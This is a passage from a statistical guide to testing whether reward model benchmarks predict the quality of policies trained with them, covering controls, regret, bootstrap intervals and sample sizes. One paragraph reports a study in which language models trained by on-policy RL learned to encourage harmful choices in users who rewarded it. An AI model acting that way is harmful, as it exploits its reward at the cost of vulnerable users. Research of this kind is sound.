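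Frick and colleagues computed their metrics for NaiveVerbosityModel, a reward model that scores answers by length alone. On pairs of right and wrong answers, its average accuracy was 46%, slightly below guessing, and it was only 31% on programming problems. A preference for long answers therefore can't raise a reward model's accuracy on these pairs. They didn't train a policy with the length model, so the experiment doesn't show how many votes length alone could have won.

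### General capability as a common cause

A reward model built on a stronger base model may get a higher benchmark score and also train a better policy. The metric might then predict policy quality only because both reflect the strength of the base model. Malik and colleagues found that the base model affects the score. With the same preference data, their best reward model scored 68.2 when they started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and 72.2 with the 70-billion-parameter version.

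Partial correlation estimates how strongly metric M and outcome Y would be related among reward models of equal capability C:

r(M,Y given C) = (r(M,Y) − r(M,C) · r(Y,C)) / √((1 − r(M,C)²) · (1 − r(Y,C)²))

Suppose a metric correlates at 0.77 with the outcome, and both correlate at 0.85 with the capability of the base model. The partial correlation between the metric and the outcome, controlling for capability, is (0.77 − 0.7225)/(1 − 0.7225) = 0.17, so a developer who already knows how capable the base models are would gain little from the metric.

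The nine reward models of Frick and colleagues allow a rough check, using the logarithm of the number of parameters as a proxy for capability. Average accuracy on the correctness pairs has a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena score and 0.17 with size. Size has a correlation of −0.28 with the Arena score, partly because the largest reward model led to the worst policy. Controlling for size raises the correlation between accuracy and the Arena score from 0.60 to 0.68, so size doesn't explain the link. The interval is very wide (−0.04 to 0.94). Each factor controlled for widens it as much as losing one data point would, so the standard error of z becomes 1/√(n − 4).

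Size is a crude measure of a base model's capability. The model's scores on tasks like those in the outcome would be better, but controlling for any imperfect measure still leaves some confounding by capability. Controlling for capability can also remove part of the effect the metric is supposed to detect, since a strong base model may train better policies because it judges answers better.

A developer choosing among finished reward models can rely on any stable correlation between benchmark score and policy quality, even one produced by a common cause such as capability. Someone who changes a training recipe to raise the benchmark score needs the score to reflect something useful besides capability, because changing only the recipe leaves capability the same.

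### Public and purpose-built reward models

Frick et al. and Shang et al. used public reward models, which differ simultaneously in size, base model, data and training method. These models resemble a developer's actual options, but comparing them can't show which difference caused a result. Wen et al. varied only the share of swapped labels in their main set of reward models, so any difference in outcomes must come from the labels or from chance. This set is less realistic, because swapped labels are random mistakes, while real reward models tend to share systematic ones.

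Changing one ingredient can still change several properties. Among the five trained reward models in the Pythia experiment, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together as the share of the policy's own answers increased, while accuracy on dataset answers mostly fell. We couldn't tell from comparing those five alone whether variance or accuracy drove the gains. The squeezed gold reward could help separate their effects because it combined perfect accuracy with low variance.

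Researchers can vary a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores separately, starting from a single reward model and without any further reward model training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a transformation that preserves the order can change the spread without affecting accuracy. To lower accuracy without changing the spread, researchers can shuffle the scores among the policy's sampled answers on a chosen share of prompts.

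A practical design uses both kinds of set. A small purpose-built set, with two base models and two levels of label noise, measures how much each factor matters. A set of public reward models then tests whether the metric still works when everything varies.

### Control reward models

A reward model trained on swapped labels isn't the only useful control. The table lists four reward models whose effect researchers can predict before training, and what to suspect if the prediction fails:

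| Control | Expected metric score | Expected outcome | If the outcome differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on swapped labels | Below guessing | Worse than the starting policy | Training is too weak, or the outcome is insensitive |
| Random scores | Same as guessing | About the same as the starting policy | Training changes the outcome whatever the reward |
| Length only | Depends on the test pairs | Longer answers, no better content | The outcome rewards length |
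| Gold reward, or a reward model known to work | High | Clear improvement | The budget is too small, or the policy has no room to improve |

A control that is meant to fail should use completely reversed preferences, because only one of Malik and colleagues' three reward models with swapped labels did severe damage. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a mild failure for a broken experiment. The gold reward is a good control only with enough training, since an imperfect reward model beat it early in the Pythia runs.

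The length control is most informative in studies that use votes or a model judge. If a policy trained only to write longer answers wins 55% of comparisons with the starting policy, a similar win rate for another policy with similar answer lengths is not evidence that it improved in anything other than length.

### Tuning to the benchmark

A metric can also stop working once people optimise for it. Frick and colleagues link the negative correlation they found between RewardBench scores and votes to the progress of top reward models since that benchmark appeared. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less for public reward models than for models they had trained themselves, and they suspect that developers may have tuned the public models to the older benchmark.

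This difference could arise without tuning. The public models come from many laboratories, while the team's own models share a few base models and datasets, so the two benchmarks would agree better on the team's models anyway. Scores at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark don't prove tuning either, because its prompts are harder and guessing earns a lower score.

A fresh test set, collected the same way as the old one, would give a better answer. Reward models released before the benchmark should score about the same on both sets. If later ones score several points lower on the fresh set, their developers probably tuned them to the old one, knowingly or not. The human preference part of PPE suits this test because Chatbot Arena can supply new votes at any time.

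### New prompts, reward models and policies

Even without tuning, a correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained policy's gain may not hold when accuracy is measured on new prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores published by Shang and colleagues give a Spearman correlation with the gain in gold reward of 0.14 for accuracy on the training prompts and −0.24 for accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts. The correlation was lower on RewardBench 2 prompts for all four language models. Choosing the reward model with the highest official RewardBench 2 score (84.1) would have given the second-lowest gain of the 13 reward models, 36% below the best.

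To test whether a metric's link to policy quality carries over to new reward models, researchers should hold out whole families. Six of the 13 reward models belong to the Skywork V2 series and probably share many strengths and errors. If five of them are used to choose a metric and the sixth to test it, the test is too easy. For this language model, accuracy on the training prompts has a correlation of 0.14 within the Skywork V2 series and 0.18 among the other seven. Both correlations are weak, so combining the two groups doesn't obscure a strong link among the other seven.

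Holding out families matters most for metrics with adjustable parts, such as a weighted average of categories. Researchers would set the weights using every family except one, predict the outcomes for the one left out, and repeat this for each family.

Testing with a second starting policy is just as important. Razin and colleagues proved that one reward model can improve some starting policies faster than another reward model does, but improve others much more slowly, even if all the policies start with the same gold reward. This happens because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. In their experiments with Pythia and Llama policies, the best of the four public reward models varied by policy.

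The same happens without training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) compares process reward models, which score each step of a solution, by using them to select answers. Their ranking varied with the model that wrote the solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B had only moderate scores on ProcessBench, a test of finding wrong steps, but came first on four of six tasks. A claim that extends beyond one particular policy needs tests on at least two policies from different lineages.

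### Independent tests of new metrics

The people who propose a metric usually run its first validation study, and they usually find that it predicts better than the alternatives. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces CARE, a benchmark of cultural knowledge and values. The researchers used GRPO to train policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. CARE scores explained more than 60% of the variance in outcomes (a correlation above 0.77), while scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% (a correlation below 0.32). The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose both the benchmark and the training prompts. Ma and colleagues likewise report that their benchmark predicts outcomes better than competing ones.

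Correlations have so far been lower when other teams ran the test. *R-Align* reported lower correlations for both RewardBench 2 and accuracy on PPE's human preference pairs, and Shang and colleagues reported the same for RewardBench 2 in their RLOO runs. These later studies used different training methods, so the metrics may have failed because of the new setting. Both teams were also proposing their own metrics, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in the existing ones.

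The fidelity score from *R-Align* is ready for such a test because the paper reports scores for many reward models that it did not use to train a policy. Two of these, RM-R1-Qwen-32B and RM-R1-DS-32B, come from another team and have similar accuracy on HelpSteer3 (75.1% and 73.2%) but very different fidelity scores (50.4% and 36.1%). A straight line relating fidelity to policy average, fitted to the seven reward models in the study, predicts averages of about 60.8 and 56.9, a gap of 3.9 points. The same kind of fit using accuracy predicts a gap of only 1.1 points.

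If seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, three training runs with each reward model would measure the gap with a standard error of 0.8 points. These six runs would be precise enough to tell the two predictions apart for this pair.

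## Which statistic should be reported?

Developers use a reward model metric to pick the best of several reward models, to reject bad ones, or to forecast how good a policy will be. A metric can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another, and a correlation coefficient doesn't show which purposes it suits. In this invented example, six reward models have scores on two metrics, P and Q, and the gain is how much the policy improves after training.

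| Reward model | Metric P | Metric Q | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 65 | 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | 70 | 55 | 6 |
| 5 | 75 | 75 | 8 |
| 6 | 80 | 50 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation with the gain is 0.82 for P and 0.02 for Q. Yet training with the reward model that scores highest on P gains 4 points, while training with the one that scores highest on Q gains 8, the largest gain of the six. P is still the better metric for rejecting bad reward models, because all three that score below 65 on it lead to gains of 2 points or less. The best reward model may have scored highest on Q by luck, since a random choice among six would find it one time in six.

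### Picking the best reward model

Selection regret, the share of the best available gain that a developer loses, is (8 − 4)/8 = 50% for P and 0% for Q. The gains that Shang and colleagues published for 13 reward models give these values, with the chosen reward model's rank by gain in brackets:

| Starting policy | Regret, chosen by accuracy | Regret, chosen by harm-aware accuracy | Average regret of a random choice | Worst possible regret |
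|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% (6th) | 0% (1st) | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% (10th) | 0% (1st) | 54% | 526% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% (7th) | 22% (11th) | 14% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% (9th) | 3% (9th) | 14% | 143% |

Regret is hard to interpret without comparing it to the regret from choosing a reward model at random. For the larger Llama policy, choosing by accuracy was no better than choosing at random. Regret can exceed 100%, because some reward models made the policy worse than it was before training.

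Percentages can mislead when policies have different amounts of room to improve. Qwen's 3% regret is a larger loss in gold reward (0.070) than OLMo's 16% regret (0.045). Reporting the loss in the outcome's units alongside the percentage avoids this problem.

A developer who can do two training runs should look at the regret of the better of the top two reward models. When accuracy is used to choose the two, this regret is zero for three of the four policies but still 16% for OLMo. The second-ranked reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, happened to be the best for those three policies.

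Wen and colleagues instead reported mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the chosen reward model's rank. For the four policies above, accuracy has an MRR of (1/6 + 1/10 + 1/7 + 1/9)/4 = 0.13, below the 0.24 expected from choosing at random among 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy has an MRR of 0.55. Because MRR uses only ranks, it suits studies with several gold models whose scales differ, but it gives a close second place and a distant one the same score.

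Regret and MRR are noisy because each depends on a single reward model per policy. For the larger Llama policy, GRM-Llama3.2-3B had the highest harm-aware accuracy, with 465 of 500 prompts correct, and the runner-up had 463. If GRM-Llama3.2-3B had got three more prompts wrong, the runner-up would have ranked first and the regret would have risen from 0% to 26%. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on different samples of answers, the best-of-N results varied by ±0.039 for Spearman's coefficient and ±0.080 for MRR.

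Researchers can reduce this dependence on a few prompts by resampling the test prompts many times, choosing a reward model each time and reporting the average regret. But every calculation still uses the same 13 reward models and their gains, so a metric that happens to favour GRM-Llama3.2-3B gets credit for three policies at once.

### Rejecting bad reward models

One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, produced the worst regrets in the table. Training the smaller Llama policy with it lowered the gold reward by 1.95, while training with any of the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. The GPT judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones less than 1% of the time. Qwen collapsed too, but OLMo gained more from this reward model than from any other.

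For the smaller Llama policy, the only reward model that failed was internlm2-1_8b-reward. Its accuracy on the training prompts ranked sixth of 13, which did not indicate a problem. On RewardBench 2 prompts, it was right only 47% of the time, and only RM-Gemma-2B did worse. A 50% cutoff on RewardBench 2 accuracy would have correctly rejected internlm2-1_8b-reward, but it would also have wrongly rejected RM-Gemma-2B.

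For that policy, RewardBench 2 accuracy has a Spearman correlation of −0.40 with the gain. Someone looking only at this coefficient would discard a metric that could have prevented the collapse. The Pearson correlation is about 0.50, because the collapse is large enough to dominate the calculation.

Researchers should fix such a cutoff in advance. Even then, the detection rate is imprecise when failures are rare. Catching three failures out of three gives a 95% interval of 29% to 100% for the true rate.

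### Ordering pairs of reward models

A developer deciding whether a new reward model is better than the current one needs to know how often the metric orders two reward models correctly. In the invented example, metric P orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, and Q orders six. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ordered correctly equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient.

In real data, some gains are too close to rank reliably. The 13 reward models form 78 pairs. For the larger Llama policy, accuracy orders 42 pairs correctly and 35 wrongly, and the remaining pair has exactly equal gains. The gains vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.010, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.008. Excluding pairs whose gains differ by less than 0.02 leaves 43. Accuracy orders 56% of these correctly and harm-aware accuracy 62%, counting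 pairs with equal metric scores as half right.

Neither result is clearly better than guessing. A useless metric orders 50% of all pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points when there are 13 reward models and about 13 points when there are nine.

A statistic that drops ties doesn't test whether a metric gives similar scores to equally good reward models. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) applies a stricter test to summarization metrics. It uses resampling to find which pairs of systems differ significantly in human ratings, does the same with each metric's scores, and checks whether the results agree. A metric can therefore be right about a pair by showing no significant difference when the human ratings show none.

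### Forecasting an outcome

Researchers can test a metric's forecasts by leaving out one reward model, fitting a line to the others and predicting the missing outcome. Repeating this for each of the six reward models gives a root-mean-square error of 2.7 points for metric P, compared with 3.4 points when the prediction is simply the average gain of the other five.

P is therefore less useful for forecasting than its correlation of 0.82 suggests. The line accounts for 68% of the variance in the gains within the sample, but it reduces the squared error by only 36% on left-out reward models. With so few points, each one strongly affects the line. For example, when the line is fitted without reward model 6, it predicts a gain of 9.3 for that model, but the actual gain is 4.

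Leaving out a whole family is a harder test. In the PPO data of Malik and colleagues, a line fitted to the 12 reward models that match the policy predicts an average of 62.8 for policies trained with the five mismatched ones. Those policies actually averaged 56.4, and the prediction was too high for all five.

### What should be resampled?

Researchers who evaluate summarization metrics have already worked through much of this. Gehrmann lists validating metrics among the problems they share with reward model researchers, and shows that reward model researchers can miss better methods by ignoring the other field. A benchmark for reward models that judge translations included no dedicated translation metric as a baseline. Gehrmann tried a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, and it was right 86% of the time on English-to-Chinese translation, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

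In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) studied how to calculate a confidence interval for a metric's correlation with human ratings. They used the bootstrap, which recomputes the correlation many times on cases drawn at random with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The scores make up a table with a row for each system and a column for each document to summarize. For a validation study, the rows would be reward models and the columns test prompts. Researchers can resample either or both, and the choice determines what the interval describes:

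- Resampling prompts estimates how much the result would change with a different test set and the same reward models. This helps a benchmark designer decide how many prompts to collect.
- Resampling reward models estimates how much it would change with other reward models of the same kind and the same prompts.
- Resampling both estimates how much it would change in a new study.

The metric and the outcome are usually measured on separate sets of prompts, so researchers should resample each set separately. If each reward model has several training runs, researchers can also resample the runs within each reward model.

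Deutsch and colleagues compared the methods by splitting the systems and documents into halves. They computed an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three sets of human ratings.

| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample documents | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resample systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
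| Resample both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher interval | 72% | 87% | 85% |

They preferred resampling both systems and documents because its coverage came closest to 95%. That target is debatable because the correlation in the second half is itself a noisy estimate, so a correct 95% interval for the true correlation should contain that estimate only about 83% of the time. By the 83% standard, resampling only systems and the Fisher interval do reasonably well, and resampling both gives intervals that are too wide in two of the three cases. Resampling only documents gives coverage that is too low by either standard.

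With 16 systems, the interval for Kendall's τ for ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts word pairs, ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be misordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs. Adding documents hardly reduces this kind of uncertainty. When Deutsch and colleagues (2022) computed the metrics on all available test documents instead of only those with human ratings, the intervals from resampling systems narrowed by just 1% and 6% on two datasets.

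The bootstrap works less well for statistics that depend on the best reward model. With 13 reward models, each one is missing from about 35% of the resamples. For harm-aware accuracy and the larger Llama policy, regret is exactly zero in about 65% of resamples because they include GRM-Llama3.2-3B.

### Leaving out one model at a time

A leave-one-out range runs from the lowest to the highest result after removing each reward model in turn. For the larger Llama policy, the regret from choosing a reward model by accuracy ranges from 0% to 26%, and by harm-aware accuracy from 0% to 16%, so the result can depend heavily on a single reward model.

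*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports such ranges alongside a bootstrap over training seeds. They trained 11 language models three times each in simulated conversations where some users reward harmful encouragement, and correlated model size with how much more each model encouraged those users than it encouraged other users. Larger models learned less of this behavior in the therapy setting but more in a general advice setting.

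| | Therapy | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with model size | −0.84 | 0.81 |
| Bootstrap over seeds, 95% interval | −0.84 to −0.57 | 0.31 to 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out range | −0.94 to −0.82 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Approximate 95% interval for new models | −0.97 to −0.39 | 0.32 to 0.96 |

The last row applies the Bonett and Wright formula to the published correlations. For the therapy setting, the resulting interval is wider than both ranges that Eshuijs and colleagues report, because neither range accounts for how the correlation might change with 11 different models. The seed bootstrap keeps the same models, and leave-one-out removes only one at a time.

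The therapy correlation lies at the edge of its bootstrap interval, probably because each resample uses one noisy run per model instead of an average of three. In a third setting, on political questions, the published leave-one-out range for model size (0.12 to 0.56) doesn't contain the correlation of 0.72 across all models. Removing one model at a time should raise the correlation in some cases and lower it in others, so the range and the full correlation probably come from different calculations.

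### Does one metric beat another?

When two metrics cover the same reward models, comparing their separate intervals is the wrong test. Both correlations use the same outcomes, so their errors are related. Williams's test, from 1959, takes this into account:

t = (r₁ − r₂) · √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / [2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³] )

D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two metrics' correlations with the outcome, r̄ is their average, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the metrics. The result follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

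In *R-Align*, the correlations on HelpSteer3 were 0.95 for the fidelity score and 0.37 for accuracy, and the two metrics correlated at 0.26 across the seven reward models. These values give D = 0.076 and t = 2.5, with a two-sided p-value of 0.07. A test by Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), which compares the Fisher-transformed correlations, gives a p-value of 0.03. Both tests rely on approximations that are doubtful with seven cases, so a result that is significant in only one of them is weak evidence. Without RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81, and both tests give a p-value of about 0.6.

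A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two metrics are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues deliberately weakened ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, by computing it on a random part of each summary. Williams's test almost never detected the difference between the weakened and ordinary versions. The test is weak when correlations are moderate. In one translation contest with correlations averaging 0.9, it found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When the researchers shifted the correlations to an average of 0.6, it found only three.

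One recommended way to compare two metrics is a permutation test that puts them on the same scale, randomly swaps their scores for individual summaries and recomputes the difference in correlation. Of the tests compared, it most often detected which metric was worse. However, with many documents, swapping individual scores makes the two shuffled metrics nearly identical, so the test can find a difference that holds only for the systems in the study. Swapping all of a reward model's scores at once is safer for claims about new reward models, but seven reward models allow only 128 combinations of swaps.

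### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, quick measurements such as blood pressure used in place of slow outcomes such as survival. A surrogate can predict the outcome for individual patients and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment improves that outcome. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, but a trial in the late 1980s found that drugs suppressing those heartbeats increased deaths.

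Ross Prentice's strict 1989 criterion requires that, once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the true outcome. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues later distinguished the association between surrogate and outcome among patients from the association, across many trials, between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome.

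| Medicine | Reward models |
|---|---|
| Patient | Answer to a prompt |
| Surrogate measurement | Reward model's score |
| True outcome | True quality of the answer |
| Trial of a treatment | Training with a reward model |
| Association among patients | Accuracy on answer pairs |
| Association across trials | Correlation between metric and outcome across reward models |

High accuracy on a million answer pairs is like a strong association among patients. It shows that the scores track quality on those answers, but not whether reward models with higher accuracy train better policies, which is the question in the last row. The counterpart of Prentice's criterion is that, among reward models with the same metric score, lineage or training data should not help predict the outcome. The metric fails this test in the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, where mismatched reward models led to worse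 policies than matched ones with similar scores.

The analogy with medical surrogates is imperfect because doctors measure a surrogate after treatment, in the patients they treated, while a reward model metric is computed from answers that existed before training. The reward model's average score for the trained policy's own answers is a closer match, but training optimizes that score directly, which can lead to overoptimization.

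## How many reward models and training runs are enough?

The number of reward models needed depends on the claim. About 30 are enough to show that a metric with a correlation of 0.5 with policy quality has some predictive value, but showing that one good metric beats another usually takes 50 or more. The main studies that trained policies used 7 to 17 reward models.

### Sample sizes for common claims

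For studies of different sizes, the second column of the table gives the 95% Fisher interval around a measured correlation of 0.7. The last two columns give the approximate chance of a significant result (two-sided, 5% level) when the population correlation is 0.5 or 0.7.

| Reward models | Interval around 0.7 | Chance of detecting 0.5 | Chance of detecting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.11 to 0.95 | 19% | 41% |
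| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 27% | 57% |
| 13 | 0.24 to 0.90 | 41% | 78% |
| 17 | 0.33 to 0.88 | 54% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 81% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 96% | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 | over 99% | over 99% |

A study with nine reward models would miss a real correlation of 0.5 about three times out of four. Increasing the number of reward models from 9 to 30 makes the confidence interval for the correlation less than half as wide, but increasing it from 50 to 100 narrows the interval by only about a third.

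Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. For a correlation θ, this requires about

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh θ)²

reward models. The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80%. For θ = 0.5, artanh θ is 0.549, so n = 3 + 5.10² = 29.

That number assumes that θ already reflects the noise in the outcome. Suppose instead that 0.5 is the correlation between the metric and a policy's average quality over infinitely many training runs, and that researchers train only one policy per reward model. If the variance in policy quality between seeds is half the variance between reward models, the expected correlation drops to 0.41 and the study needs 45 reward models.

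| Claim | Needed with a noise-free outcome | Needed with one noisy run each |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation of 0.3 isn't zero | 85 | 129 |
| A correlation of 0.5 isn't zero | 29 | 45 |
| A correlation of 0.7 isn't zero | 14 | 22 |
| A metric at 0.7 beats one at 0.5 | about 50 | about 90 |

The last row assumes that the two metrics correlate at 0.8 with each other. Without noise, different approximations for comparing related correlations give 45 to 54 reward models, so 50 is a reasonable target. If the metrics correlate at only 0.5 with each other, less of their random error cancels out and the number roughly doubles, to 106. Distinguishing metrics with correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 takes about 170 reward models. With nine reward models, Williams's test for 0.7 against 0.5 has an expected t of 1.1, below the 2.4 needed for significance.

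Ma and colleagues compared their benchmark with two others using six reward models. Their benchmark's Spearman correlation with the PPO results was 0.37, against 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two, but with only six models the 95% interval for 0.37 runs from about −0.65 to 0.92. They call their rankings statistically robust, but the intervals they report account for the uncertainty from having 767 to 1,074 test pairs per subject, not from having six reward models.

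### Splitting 60 runs between reward models and seeds

With a fixed number of runs, researchers can train one policy on each of many reward models or several policies on each of a few. Suppose there are 60 runs, the true correlation is 0.7, and seed variance is again half the variance between reward models. The expected test statistic is artanh r · √(n − 3), where n is the number of reward models and r is the true correlation reduced by seed noise.

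| Reward models | Runs each | Reliability | Expected correlation | Expected test statistic | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 4.9 | over 99% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 3.8 | 97% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 3.2 | 89% |
| 12 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 68% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 30% |

Extra runs bring the expected correlation closer to 0.7, but the loss of reward models costs more. Let s be the seed variance divided by the variance between reward models. With N runs in total and k runs per reward model, the square of the test statistic is roughly proportional to

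N / (k + s)

This always falls as k rises. Repeating a run averages out only seed noise. Adding a new reward model also averages out the scatter around the line, which is how much better or worse reward models are than their metric scores suggest. Even if seed variance were four times the variance between reward models, 60 reward models with one run each would give an expected statistic of 2.4, compared with 2.0 for 20 reward models with three runs each.

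The calculation changes if each new reward model is expensive. If obtaining one costs c and a training run costs p, the best number of runs per reward model is about

k = √(s · c / p)

A public reward model takes almost no compute to obtain, so one policy run per reward model is best. Malik and colleagues used 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 768 for a PPO run. With s = 0.5, this gives k = 0.2, so one run is again best. Suppose instead that a reward model takes 128 GPU-hours, a small policy run takes 20, and seed variance equals the variance between reward models. Then k is 2.5, and two or three runs per reward model make sense.

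### Why some repeats are still needed

If a study trains only one policy per reward model and finds a correlation near zero, the metric may be useless or the measured differences in policy quality may be mostly noise. Repeating the training run for some of the reward models distinguishes between these explanations.

Ten reward models with two runs each are usually enough for a rough estimate of the standard deviation between seeds. The true value then probably lies between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate, compared with 0.6 to 2.9 times if only four reward models are repeated. Researchers should choose which reward models to repeat before seeing any outcomes, and should include models from across the range of metric scores. If they repeat only surprising results, the second runs will tend to be less surprising, and averaging them in will bias the results towards what the researchers expected.

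In the published runs of Shang and colleagues, the estimated s is between 0.07 and 0.19 across four language models, leaving out one reward model whose policies collapsed in two cases. With noise that low, a third run adds little. If the true correlation is 0.5 and s = 0.1, their 13 reward models with three runs each give an expected test statistic of 1.7 per language model, while 39 reward models with one run each would give 3.1. But s may be far above 1 among reward models as similar as Malik and colleagues' nine decent ones, so s = 0.5 is only a middle-of-the-range guess for planning.

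Shang and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama model on a different set of about 2,000 prompts, and the standard deviation between seeds rose from about 0.01 to 0.05. It was between 0.03 and 0.06 for each of the 12 reward models that didn't collapse. Standard deviations from three independent runs normally vary much more than that, so each seed probably shifted all the policies up or down together. Researchers should use the same seeds for every reward model, so that such a shift doesn't affect the ranking, and publish the result of each run, so that readers can subtract the shift.

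### When suitable reward models run out

Researchers can't always find 60 suitable reward models. Malik and colleagues tested 113 with best-of-N but restricted PPO to those that shared the policy's tokenizer. Many public reward models also come from the same few series. For example, six of the 13 that Shang and colleagues used are Skywork V2 models.

Related reward models count for less than unrelated ones. Suppose a study has n reward models in families of m. Let ρ_M be the share of the metric's variance that lies between families, and ρ_Y the same share for the outcome. When the metric and the outcome are unrelated, the sample is worth about

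n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ_M · ρ_Y)

independent reward models. If both shares are 0.7, then 60 reward models in ten families of six are worth about 17. Doubling every family to 12 gives 120 reward models that are worth about 19, and no further growth of the same ten families can bring the number above 20.

Researchers can create more families by training their own reward models from different base models and preference datasets. Changing only the learning rate or the number of passes over the data mostly adds models to existing families. Once no new families are available, the remaining runs are better used to test a second starting policy or to repeat earlier runs.

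### What the runs cost

Malik and colleagues did 17 PPO runs, which took 13,056 GPU-hours, mainly on Nvidia H100s. They also trained about 120 small reward models and five with 70 billion parameters, which took 1,280 GPU-hours each. If each small reward model is counted as one training pass, the total is about 27,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project used 55,000. Second and third passes explain part of the difference. Anyone planning a study should still expect pilots, failed runs and evaluations to use perhaps as much compute as the planned runs.

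Training smaller policies takes much less compute. Shang and colleagues used two H100s per run for their two smallest language models and four for the others. They don't report how long the runs took, but the 156 runs used three GPUs on average, so each hour per run adds 468 GPU-hours to the total. Unless the runs lasted more than 28 hours each, all 156 together used fewer GPU-hours than Malik and colleagues' 17.

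The number of training steps is a poor guide to the cost. Each step can involve a few answers or thousands:

- Shang and colleagues ran about 610 steps with 32 prompts each and four answers per prompt, or about 78,000 answers.
- Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories in runs of about 460 steps. With 192 prompts per step and two answers per prompt, a run had about 177,000 answers.
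- *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) used only 90 GRPO steps. But with a batch size of 512 and eight answers per prompt, a run had about 370,000 answers if the batch size counts prompts. Each answer could be up to 12,000 tokens long, compared with 512 in Shang and colleagues' runs.

The plans below assume that a small run takes 40 GPU-hours, for example four GPUs for ten hours. This figure is a guess, and researchers should replace it with the GPU-hours used in a pilot run. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, a small run costs $120 and a PPO run like those of Malik and colleagues costs about $2,300.

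### Three plans

| | About 20 runs | About 60 runs | About 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policies | 1 | 1 | 2, from different lineages |
| Reward models in the main analysis | 14 | 46 | 87 for each policy |
| Repeats with a second seed | 4 | 10 | 10 for each policy |
| Control runs | 2 | 4 | 3 for each policy |
| GPU-hours with small runs | 800 | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| GPU-hours at 768 per run | 15,360 | 46,080 | 153,600 |

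**Twenty runs** can test whether a metric chosen in advance has a strong link with the outcome. The outcome should be easy to measure precisely, such as the share of maths problems solved. The two controls should be a reward model with reversed preferences and one known to work. If the measured correlation is 0.6, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.86. That is enough to claim that the metric carries some information in this setting, but not to say how much. If the measured correlation is zero, the upper limit is 0.53, so the study can rule out a very strong link. With the seed noise assumed earlier, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7 is only 58%.

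A better use of 20 runs may be to test one property of reward models in matched pairs. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that name the better of two stories directly with judges that reason in writing first. On fixed test pairs, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model, a larger model trained on readers' votes. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. If the settings were independent and the kind of judge made no difference, a split of at least seven to one in either direction would occur 7% of the time, and a split of eight to zero less than 1%. The settings share judges and policies, so the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

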